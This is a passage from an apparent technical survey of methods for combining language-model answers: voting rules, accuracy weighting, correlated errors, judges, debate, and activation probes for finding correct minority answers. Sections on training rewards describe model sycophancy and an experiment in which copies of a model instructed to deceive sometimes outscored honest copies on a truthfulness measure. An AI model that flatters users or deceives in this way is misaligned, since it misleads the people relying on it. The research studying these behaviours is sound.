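| Inverse | (1 − a)v + a(1 − v) | (2v − 1) × a |

All three are positive exactly when v is more than half, so the three rules always choose the same answer and none can recover a correct minority. Ai and colleagues prove that, for models that do no worse than guessing and whose errors are independent, the correct answer's expected excess is largest under the inverse rule and smallest under the surprisingly popular rule. They describe this as the inverse rule outperforming the majority, but the simple case shows that a larger excess doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

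The rules can give different answers when some models are better than others. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two of four models are always right and the other two guess. When both guessers vote for the wrong option, the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the wrong option, because the two reliable models always agree, so their votes are unsurprising. The inverse rule picks the correct option.

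Ai and colleagues tested the rules on 16 groups of four models, using three data sets. In the first, the models choose the better of two chatbot responses. In the second, MMLU, they answer questions from a broad academic test with four options per question. In the third, they predict whether a mother in India will listen to a recorded health message.

| Data set | Groups in which surprisingly popular beat majority | Majority, four strongest models | Inverse rule, four strongest models |
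|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 15 of 16 | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| MMLU | 0 of 16 | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Health messages | 4 of 16 | 85.2% | 85.8% |

The original rule succeeded on the first data set, which doesn't fit Ai and colleagues' explanation that the rule is weak because language models lack the systematic biases it corrects. Its success may have more to do with ties, which are common with four voters and two options.

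The inverse rule's gains over majority voting are consistent but small, and they matter less on questions where strong models share a wrong answer. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of them, the inverse rule on 18.7%, and voting weighted by each model's estimated accuracy on 24.8%.

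### Using surprise as a training reward

Some researchers use surprise to train models rather than to choose among their answers. Mytsyk and colleagues used it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to match the user's opinion. They sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them as a crowd with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards surprisingly common answers and accurate predictions of how others will answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists the need for many respondents as a major drawback of the truth serum, but with a language model, adding respondents only takes more computing.

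The training made SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, less sycophantic. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user did so rose from 80% to 93%. When the user voiced no opinion, accuracy fell by two points with the ordinary prompt and stayed the same with the prompt that also asked for a prediction. So the reward made the model keep the answer it would have given without the user's opinion. On the same questions, three of the four other models that Mytsyk and colleagues trained showed no significant reduction in sycophancy.

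This fits their theory, which defines an honest response as one that reports the model's own belief, true or not. They also prove that a group of identical answers with fully confident predictions scores exactly zero, so the training has no effect on a misconception that the model repeats every time. The reward also can't be used to distinguish truth from its opposite, because the scores would stay the same if every answer to a true-or-false question were reversed and the predictions changed to match. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that telling the truth is the best strategy under a related reward, with the same exception for consistently swapped answers.

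The predictions may not be necessary, because Mytsyk and colleagues got a similar reduction in sycophancy from the Peer Truth Serum, the scheme that inspired Goel's score. It rewards a response for matching another response, and the reward is larger if the model has rarely given that answer to the question before.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer for helping to predict what other models say. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of another model's answer with and without seeing the answer being scored, and the score is

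log P(other answer given this answer) − log P(other answer)

The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess others' mistakes, while someone who has made a mistake can't guess the solution. This makes sense for a maths problem with its working shown, but less so for a popular misconception, because one answer of "arthritis" is a good clue that the next will be the same.

Across mathematical subjects, models' average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with their accuracy. For general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues also scored groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B after instructing some of them to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. A much smaller expert still mostly scored the honest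 copies higher when there were two deceivers, but its results were mixed with three.

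## Using other models as voters and judges

When one model repeats a myth in every sample, another model may give the correct answer. The second model can add its answers to the pool as extra votes, or it can read the pool and judge which answer is right. Both methods help only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

### Measuring correlated errors

Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. They are both wrong on 100 questions, and on 60 of those they choose the same wrong option. Independent errors would coincide on only about 40 questions (20% of 20%). A standard correlation coefficient measures the excess. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a share b of the questions, it is

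(b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

This is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always fail together. In the example it is 0.375.

The coefficient ignores whether two models' wrong answers match, which is what matters for voting. Researchers therefore also report how often models give the same wrong answer, but this rate depends on which questions they include.

| Questions counted | Number | Share with the same wrong answer |
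|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 100 | 60% |
| First model wrong | 200 | 30% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 6% |

Even the first figure needs a chance baseline. Two models that picked wrong options at random would match 33% of the time on four-option questions and every time on two-option questions, which have only one wrong answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a competition maths problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Their paper cites similar findings from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025). *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025), which they also cite, found that errors are more correlated among more capable models and among models with similar training.

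By contrast, Tan and colleagues (2025), who use a second model's activations to detect errors, report that another model shared only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors. That percentage includes errors on questions the second model answered correctly, so it could be low even if the two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. For example, a second model that missed 18% of those questions and gave the first model's answer on 53% of its misses would produce about the same figure. The low overlap is encouraging for correcting a wrong majority, although a model that avoids one wrong answer may still give another.

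Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the example, the two models agree on 760 questions and are wrong on 60 (8%) of them. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would be wrong on only 2% of the questions they agreed on.

### Agreement on random strings

Models trained on similar text could agree because they have learned the same facts and myths. To look for other causes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice is correct, so shared knowledge of the answer can't produce agreement.

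They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement comes from how often each model picks each letter overall, so a shared preference for B doesn't raise the score. The score reached about 0.35 for some pairs of models. If both models in such a pair picked the four letters equally often, they would match on 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance. The pattern of agreement across pairs was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

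Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models share tendencies beyond shared knowledge. But the random strings may have unintentionally suggested answers. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 94 printable ones, about 75% of the strings contain at least one capital A, B, C or D. Models that tend to copy a letter they have just read would then often agree. This would still be a shared habit, but we could infer little from it about shared errors on factual questions.

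### How much a second model adds to coverage

A second model can raise coverage by adding correct answers that the first almost never gives, but models tend to fail on the same questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzed 10,000 samples per model for each of 128 competition maths problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. A calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 percentage points from mixing the two models, but the actual gain was 1.6. In a public benchmark of 500 software issues, 26 were not solved by even one of the 175 AI systems that developers had submitted.

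Iyengar also derives when a second model deserves some of the samples. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that one sample from model A or model B is right on a given question. If A would otherwise supply all N samples, giving some of them to B can raise coverage when

E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_B)] < E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_A)]

where E is the average over questions. The factor (1 − p_A)^N is the chance that A gets the question wrong in all N samples. With 20 samples, it is 0.82 if p_A is 1%, but about one in a million if p_A is 50%. The second model therefore has to do well on the questions that the first almost never gets right, and its overall accuracy matters much less.

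### Weighting models by the independence of their errors

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found some evidence that independence also matters for combining forecasts. Douven asked 15 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how likely 254 statements about events were to be true. The main test used 94 statements whose outcomes became known after every model's training data ended. The average of the 15 probabilities was on the right side of 50% for only 51.1% of these statements.

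Douven then trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, on 160 older questions. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and at −0.08 with its individual performance. This fits the idea that adding a distinctive voter helps more than adding an accurate but redundant one. With only 15 models, however, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

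The combined forecasts were also at best slightly better than answering 50% every time. Douven scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The plain average scored 0.313 and the logistic regression 0.241, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Douven also found a formula that used only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku and scored 0.243. It only produces probabilities between 27% and 73%, so much of its advantage over the average probably comes from avoiding extreme forecasts. The logistic regression did have some real signal, with an AUROC of 0.633 compared with 0.498 for the plain average.

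### Weighting models by accuracy

Ai and colleagues derive the best way to combine votes when the models' errors are independent. Suppose model i answers K-option questions correctly with probability x_i. Shuffling the options makes each wrong letter equally likely, with probability (1 − x_i)/(K − 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an option is correct is proportional to the product of

- x_i for every model that chose it, and
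- (1 − x_i)/(K − 1) for every model that chose something else.

Dividing by the product of (1 − x_i)/(K − 1) over all the models doesn't change which option comes out ahead. It leaves a factor of (K − 1)x_i / (1 − x_i) for each model that chose the option. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

w_i = ln((K − 1)x_i / (1 − x_i))

A model that guesses at random has accuracy 1/K and weight 0. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 27 = 3.30, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 4.5 = 1.50. If two 60% models agree on an answer and the 90% model chooses another, the 90% model's answer wins by 3.30 to 3.01. Under the rule, that answer has a 55% chance of being correct, compared with 41% for the majority's answer. If a third 60% model joined the majority, the majority's total would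 rise to 4.51 and its answer would win.

In the group of three, the weighted vote always returns the best model's answer, so it is no more accurate than that model alone. Ai and colleagues prove that a weighted vote is more accurate than its best member only if that member's weight is less than the sum of the other members' weights.

If all the voters are equally accurate, they get equal weights, and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. Ai and colleagues conclude that majority voting is the best way to combine repeated samples from one model. Their conclusion is about average accuracy, so the vote could still fail on nearly every popular misconception.

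### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

The weights require each model's accuracy, which normally means having a set of questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues avoid this by using how often the models agree. If errors are independent, models i and j give the same answer with probability

a_ij = x_i x_j + (1 − x_i)(1 − x_j) / (K − 1)

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers matching mistakes. The equation becomes simpler if we rescale accuracy and agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

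d_i = (K x_i − 1) / (K − 1) and c_ij = (K a_ij − 1) / (K − 1)

Then c_ij = d_i d_j, and three models are enough to find every accuracy. For the first model,

d₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

In the earlier example, the 90% model agrees with each of the others on 55.3% of questions, and the others agree with each other on 41.3%. The formula correctly gives d₁ = 0.867, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

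With more models, Ai and colleagues choose the accuracies that best fit all the observed agreement rates. As a shortcut, they also try treating the answers from their inverse surprisingly popular rule as correct and counting how often each model gives them. Both methods need the models' answers to many questions.

Shared misconceptions can badly distort these estimates. Suppose the two 60% models have learned many of the same myths and agree on 60% of questions instead of 41.3%, while everything else stays the same. The formula now estimates their accuracy at 76% and the best model's at 69%, although the best model is right 90% of the time. Their weights become 2.26 each, compared with 1.92 for the best model.

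The method also requires every model to do better than guessing. On two-option questions, models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, and so do models that are each right 20% of the time. Because the agreement rate is the same in both cases, Ai and colleagues assume that the models do better than guessing. That is reasonable for a broad academic test, but it could be false for a collection of popular misconceptions.

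Ai and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption by letting questions differ in difficulty. A model of ability β then answers a question of easiness α correctly with probability

e^(αβ) / (K − 1 + e^(αβ))

where neither α nor β can be negative. This allows models to fail together on hard questions. But accuracy on the hardest questions only falls to 1/K, the same as guessing. The extension therefore leaves out misconceptions, on which models choose one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

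### What the inverse rule rewards

After the options are shuffled, the surprisingly popular rule and its inverse version from Ai and colleagues both reduce to weighted votes. Let s be a model's average rescaled agreement (c) with the other models.

| Rule | Weight of the model's vote |
|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 1 − s |
| Majority | 1 |
| Inverse | 1 + s / (K − 1) |

The inverse rule gives more weight to models that usually agree with the rest, and the original rule gives them less. If errors are independent, more accurate models agree with the others more often, so the inverse rule favours them. This explains Ai and colleagues' theorem that the correct answer's expected lead is largest under the inverse rule and smallest under the original rule. The inverse rule's advantage over majority voting is the sum of s × d across the models, divided by the number of options, K, so it shrinks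 as K grows.

The ranking can reverse when errors are correlated. Suppose three similar models repeat a myth and two others answer correctly on a two-option question. The three similar models have a rescaled agreement of 0.9 with each other, and every other pair has 0.3, so s is 0.6 for each of the three and 0.3 for each of the other two.

| Rule | Total for the myth | Total for the truth |
|---|---|---|
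| Surprisingly popular | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Majority | 3 | 2 |
| Inverse | 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 | 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 |

Only the original rule recovers the truth here, because it discounts models that usually vote together. It would discount them just as much on a question they got right, so it isn't a safe replacement for the majority. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer the inverse rule in groups whose members share many myths.

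In a group of four models, the inverse rule can also in principle do little more than break ties. With four answer options, no weight can exceed 1.33, so one model can never outvote two.

### Results for weighted votes

Ai and colleagues estimated these weights without using correct answers and tested them on the same three data sets as the inverse rule. The table shows the results for the four strongest models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

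| Data set | Majority | Weighted vote | Best single model | Wrong majorities corrected | Correct majorities spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 2,545 (16%) | 1,727 (4.2%) |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% | 1,821 (16%) | 659 (0.7%) |
| Health messages | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 264 (15%) | 195 (1.9%) |

The weighted vote beat the majority on all three by statistically significant margins. But on MMLU, GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than any of the votes, with a quarter of the calls. Ai and colleagues leave the best single model out of the comparison because finding it requires correct answers. Yet their method estimates each model's accuracy without correct answers, so a user could pick the model with the highest estimate.

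Some of the largest gains seem to come from following a single good model. On the health messages, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 70.1% to 84.3% for a group made up of Phi-4 and the weaker model from each of the other three families. It scored the same 84.3% in every group that included both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, whichever Qwen and Llama models made up the rest, so it was probably just following Phi-4. Identifying a good model without labels is useful, but it can't correct that model's misconceptions.

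Adding the four weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on MMLU from 90.4% to about 88.6%. If errors were independent and the estimated accuracies were right, extra voters could never lower the expected accuracy of the best weighting. At least one of those assumptions must have failed.

The closest of these tests to a shared misconception is the subset of MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The weighted vote answered 24.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 17.2% for the majority vote. The correct answer can have at most two votes here, so a majority vote can get it right only by winning a tie. If ties are broken at random, the 17.2% implies that about 34% of the questions had a tie involving the correct answer. The weighted vote could reach 24.8% just by choosing the right side in 72% of those ties. The result is good evidence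 that the weights help when the models are evenly split, but weak evidence that they can recover an answer that only one model gives.

The inverse rule's 18.7% on this subset amounts to about 11,300 errors, more than the roughly 11,000 it made on all of MMLU. This is probably because Ai and colleagues reran the methods on the subset alone. The agreement rates would then have come only from questions with shared errors, where agreement is a poor guide to accuracy.

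### Training a model to read the candidates

A model that reads the candidates' reasoning has more evidence than a vote count provides. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to do this for maths problems. They gave it a problem and eight attempted solutions, told it that any, all or none may be correct, and asked for a final solution. The model can adopt a candidate or write a new solution. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when its final answer matched the known answer.

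Zhao and colleagues built the training data from about 40,000 problems. They sampled 128 solutions to each problem and divided them into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its majority answer was wrong and easy otherwise. Easy sets outnumbered hard ones by 2.7 to one, so following the majority would work in most cases if a model trained on all of them. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones.

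The table shows accuracy on four maths contests of 30 problems each. The AIME appeared earlier, and HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Contest | Majority of 8 | Reader, untrained | Trained on hard sets only | Trained on the mix | Trained on all sets | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 70.7% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 61.4% |
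| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 29.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 28.9% | 44.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a mixture of hard sets, where the majority is wrong, and easy sets, where it is right. Training only on hard sets was barely better than no training, and on two of the contests the trained model was less accurate than a plain vote. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model rarely earns a reward on hard sets, which gives it little to learn from. Training only on hard sets also gives it no examples of correct majorities. Results were similar when the number of easy sets was anywhere from 5% to 50% of the number of hard ones.

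The trained reader also beat the majority when the solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Its margin was about one point on the two AIME contests, 4.3 points on HMMT 2025 and 8.4 points on HMMT 2024. Reading eight solutions and writing an answer took about a third as many output tokens as generating one new solution.

The reader gave some correct answers that few or none of the candidates had reached. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, only one of the eight candidates was right, and the reader chose it after comparing their counting arguments. In another, all eight were wrong, so selection alone would have failed, but the reader combined their useful steps into a correct solution.

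The gains were largest when the most common answer had few votes. When most candidates agreed, the trained reader was only about as accurate as the majority. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many correct minority answers the reader recovered, but this pattern suggests it rarely improved on a large, confident majority, which is the kind a popular misconception produces. A maths solution also contains steps the reader can check, while two short answers about cracking your knuckles may offer nothing to compare.

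In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) tested a trained selector on misconceptions. The selector chose among answers from three small models using features such as how similar the answers were, how confident each model was and how well another model rated the reasoning. Kallem reports that it was 50.1% accurate on TruthfulQA, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote and 45.1% for the best single model.

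This would be welcome evidence, but the reported details are inconsistent. Kallem describes sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. In one example, models that repeat a vaccine myth outnumber two truthful models, which is impossible in a group of three.

### Judges that accept the same wrong answer

A judge can also accept or reject each candidate separately. Iyengar analyzed verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to 500 competition maths problems. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

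Asking more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted, just as drawing more samples can. If 75% of judges would accept a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine judges chosen independently at random accepts it 95% of the time. If only 25% would accept it, the majority accepts it 5% of the time.

Iyengar derives when extra calls reduce the share of correct answers among those accepted. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one call accepts correct and wrong answers, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. For a given question, more calls reduce that share if

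F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

On the maths problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a relative increase of 5.2%) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers (2.6%). The extra calls were mostly wasted, since they changed final accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either direction.

On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine judge calls accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones than a single call. With 64 candidates per question, they raised final accuracy by 4.8 points. A panel of judges is therefore useful when most wrong answers get fewer than half of the judges' votes. That is less likely when the wrong answers reflect misconceptions that the judges learned from the same kind of text.

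The accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring candidate also depends on the subject. In maths, the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models (models trained to rate answers) was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single judge call.

Wrong answers from stronger models may also be harder to catch. Iyengar compared how programs did on a basic set of tests and on a more thorough set. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Reward models showed a similar pattern with maths answers from two Llama models, but it disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each one. A judge therefore needs to be tested again when the model that writes the answers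 is upgraded.

### Debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again, usually for several rounds. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), argue that debate can strengthen a misconception the models share. In their mathematical model, a debater infers which underlying idea best explains the responses it has read, and each response that fits an idea multiplies that idea's weight. If each repetition of a myth doubles the odds in its favour, six identical responses multiply them by 64. The debater treats the repetitions as separate evidence, even if all six models learned the myth from the same sources.

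Estornell and Liu prove that, in this model, the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of the debaters share a misconception. In their experiments with GPT-3.5, two small Llama models and Mistral-7B, debaters also became more likely to give an answer as more of the responses they read contained it. To counter this, Estornell and Liu kept only a varied, relevant subset of responses between rounds. They also had a model list the misconceptions in each response and write a corrected version.

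On TruthfulQA, one GPT-3.5 model was right 61% of the time, six copies debating reached 63%, and the modified debate reached 69%. The difference between 61% and 63% is within the margin of error. Replacing three of the copies with Llama-3-8B lowered the ordinary debate to 56%, below GPT-3.5 alone. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't include a majority vote over the six first answers, so it can't show whether ten rounds of debate are more accurate than that vote.

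## Choosing an answer with a probe on internal activations

Unlike an extra voter or a judge, a probe needs no second model, because it uses the activations that the first one computes for each answer. It scores every answer separately, so a single "Blaenavon" can beat 29 copies of "Caerleon". The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers, and label each of its answers right or wrong.
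2. For each answer, record the activations at one layer and one token, usually a list of a few thousand numbers.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those numbers.
4. On a new question, score every answer in the pool.
5. Return the answer with the highest score.

The logistic regression estimates the probability that an answer is correct as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

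Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

If two answers to the same question have activations h₁ and h₂, the first scores higher whenever w·(h₁ − h₂) is positive. Anything that raises every answer's score equally, such as a sign that the question is easy, therefore cancels out, as it does in a confidence-weighted vote.

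### Which token to read

Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best on the exact answer tokens, the part of a response that determines whether it is correct. For example, "Hartford" is the exact answer in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The table shows the AUROC of probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to work out which person a pronoun refers to.

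| Token | TriviaQA | Maths problems | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe at the end of the question can't choose between samples, because the model hasn't written anything and the activations are the same for every sample. It still reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA by separating easy questions from hard ones. AUROC across many questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will select answers.

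The same caution applies to *LLM Microscope*, in which Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used activations at the first output token to predict whether answers were correct. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, their classifier was right 75.9% of the time, while always guessing "correct" would have been right 69.9% of the time. They didn't test choosing among samples.

Finding the exact answer within a response takes an extra step. When simple text matching failed, Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct copy the short answer out of the full response, then used a program to locate those words in it.

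The choice of layer seems to matter less. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to choose among the reasoning model Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA questions. They tried each of the model's 40 layers, and accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8%.

### Training on right and wrong answers to the same question

What a probe learns depends on the labeled answers used to train it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) warns against two common ways of collecting them.

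Some researchers train the probe on wrong answers they invented. The model would rarely give most of these, so the probe may learn to recognize likely answers instead of correct ones. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) examined an older training set whose false statements came from random substitutions, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. They found that probes had trouble generalizing from artificial statements to model-generated answers.

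Other researchers label the model's own answers as right or wrong, often with one answer per question. The right answers then come mostly from questions the model can usually answer, and the wrong ones from questions it usually can't. A probe can do well on this data just by detecting whether a question is familiar to the model.

Gekhman and colleagues instead trained the probe on a right and a wrong answer to each question. They took 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0 and used those answers as the right ones. For each question, they then drew 200 more samples at temperature 2 and picked one of the wrong answers at random. Because both answers belong to the same question, the probe can't separate them by how familiar the question is and has to learn from the answers themselves.

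The researchers didn't test whether these pairs work better than the alternatives. The pairs are also poorly suited to studying misconceptions, because the right answer is always the one the model gives at temperature 0. A probe could still learn to favour likely answers, which would lead it to choose wrongly when the likeliest answer is a myth. Adding questions on which the model usually repeats a myth but sometimes answers correctly should reduce this problem.

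Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Correctness Is a Direction* that the contrast between right and wrong answers matters. Instead of fitting a regression, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer on each of 50 science questions, then averaged the differences to get the weights. With Gemma-2-2B, these weights chose the right option on 66.5% of new multiple-choice questions, compared with 44.4% for choosing the most probable option. Accuracy fell to 27.6% when they subtracted the activations for a blank answer instead, which produced weights that mostly captured what all answers have in common.

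On TruthfulQA, the same method was right 72–81% of the time across several models, compared with 29–40% for choosing the most probable option. But the method chose from the benchmark's listed answers, and the comparison didn't include a majority vote. An October 2026 listing gives the paper a far more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so Armstrong and colleagues may have revised their conclusions.

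### Choosing among 30 samples

Orgad and colleagues used probes to choose from the 30-sample pools that they had sorted by type. They compared this with the answer at temperature 0, a random sample and the majority answer. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Type of pool | Temperature 0 | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
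| Consistently incorrect, correct answer present | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, correct answer present | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Many answers, correct answer absent | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model usually refuses | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |

The consistently incorrect pools most resemble a popular misconception. When one of these pools contained the correct answer, the probe chose it 53% of the time. A random sample was right 15% of the time, so the correct answer appeared in four or five of the 30 samples on average. One question asked which star of a 1940 film musical became famous for extravagant hats. The model answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda once, but the probe chose Carmen Miranda, the correct answer.

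The probe also overturned correct majorities, and in the mostly correct pools it was 10 points less accurate than the majority. On a question set containing only these pools and the consistently incorrect pools that include the correct answer, the probe would do worse than the majority if the mostly correct pools were more than about five times as common.

The paper's tables show that the probe's gains are in many-answer pools that contain the correct answer. The text mistakenly reports substantial gains in many-answer pools that never contain it, where no selection rule could succeed and the tables show 0% accuracy for the probe.

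Results varied with the model and the task. Each cell gives the majority's accuracy, then the probe's.

| Model | TriviaQA | Maths problems | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65% → 62% | 49% → 60% | 62% → 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67% → 71% | 57% → 70% | 77% → 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% → 68% | 62% → 70% | 66% → 84% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71% → 73% | 91% → 91% | 76% → 83% |

On TriviaQA, the gains were small for the two instruct models and zero for the two base models, which have had only pre-training. In base Mistral-7B's consistently incorrect pools, the probe picked a correct answer 27% of the time, not far above the 20% for a random sample.

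The largest gains were on Winobias with the base models. This is encouraging because a stereotype pushes a model towards one kind of wrong answer, much as a misconception does. But the probe was trained on sentences of the same kind, with labels showing where the stereotype was wrong. Someone trying to correct an unknown misconception would have no such examples.

Orgad and colleagues trained their probe on one answer per question, so a probe can recover some minority answers without the pairs that *Inside-Out* recommends. They present selection as a way to diagnose what a model encodes, not as a way to reduce errors.

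### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues asked more precisely whether a model can know an answer that it rarely gives. For a given question and a method of scoring answers, they define knowledge as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if scores based on its activations give a clearly higher average K than any score based on its token probabilities.

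One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored the candidate answers from Gemma-2-9B. The judge accepted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
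| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Token probability ranks three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight, so K, the fraction ranked correctly, is 0.375, 0.625 and 1. The probe gives even its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, but selection depends only on the order of the scores. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. Without it, the probe would still have chosen a correct answer, "Volvo", but by a narrow margin, with a score of 0.080 against 0.065 for the next answer.

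The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe had a higher K than every score based on token probabilities for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best of those scores was always P(True), so models can often verify answers that they rarely generate.

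Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.989 and 0.980.

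A constant bias towards "yes" doesn't affect which answer P(True) selects, because it raises every candidate's score equally. Anyone with access to token probabilities can therefore try P(True) before training a probe. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, on reasoning problems, choosing the single answer with the highest P(True) was less accurate than voting.

### Losses from sampling and from selection

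A higher K doesn't necessarily lead to many more correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues also used each method to choose an answer from each question's 1,000 samples. The table shows average accuracy for the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Temperature 0 | 21.2% |
| Majority | 22.0% |
| Highest token probability | 22.3% |
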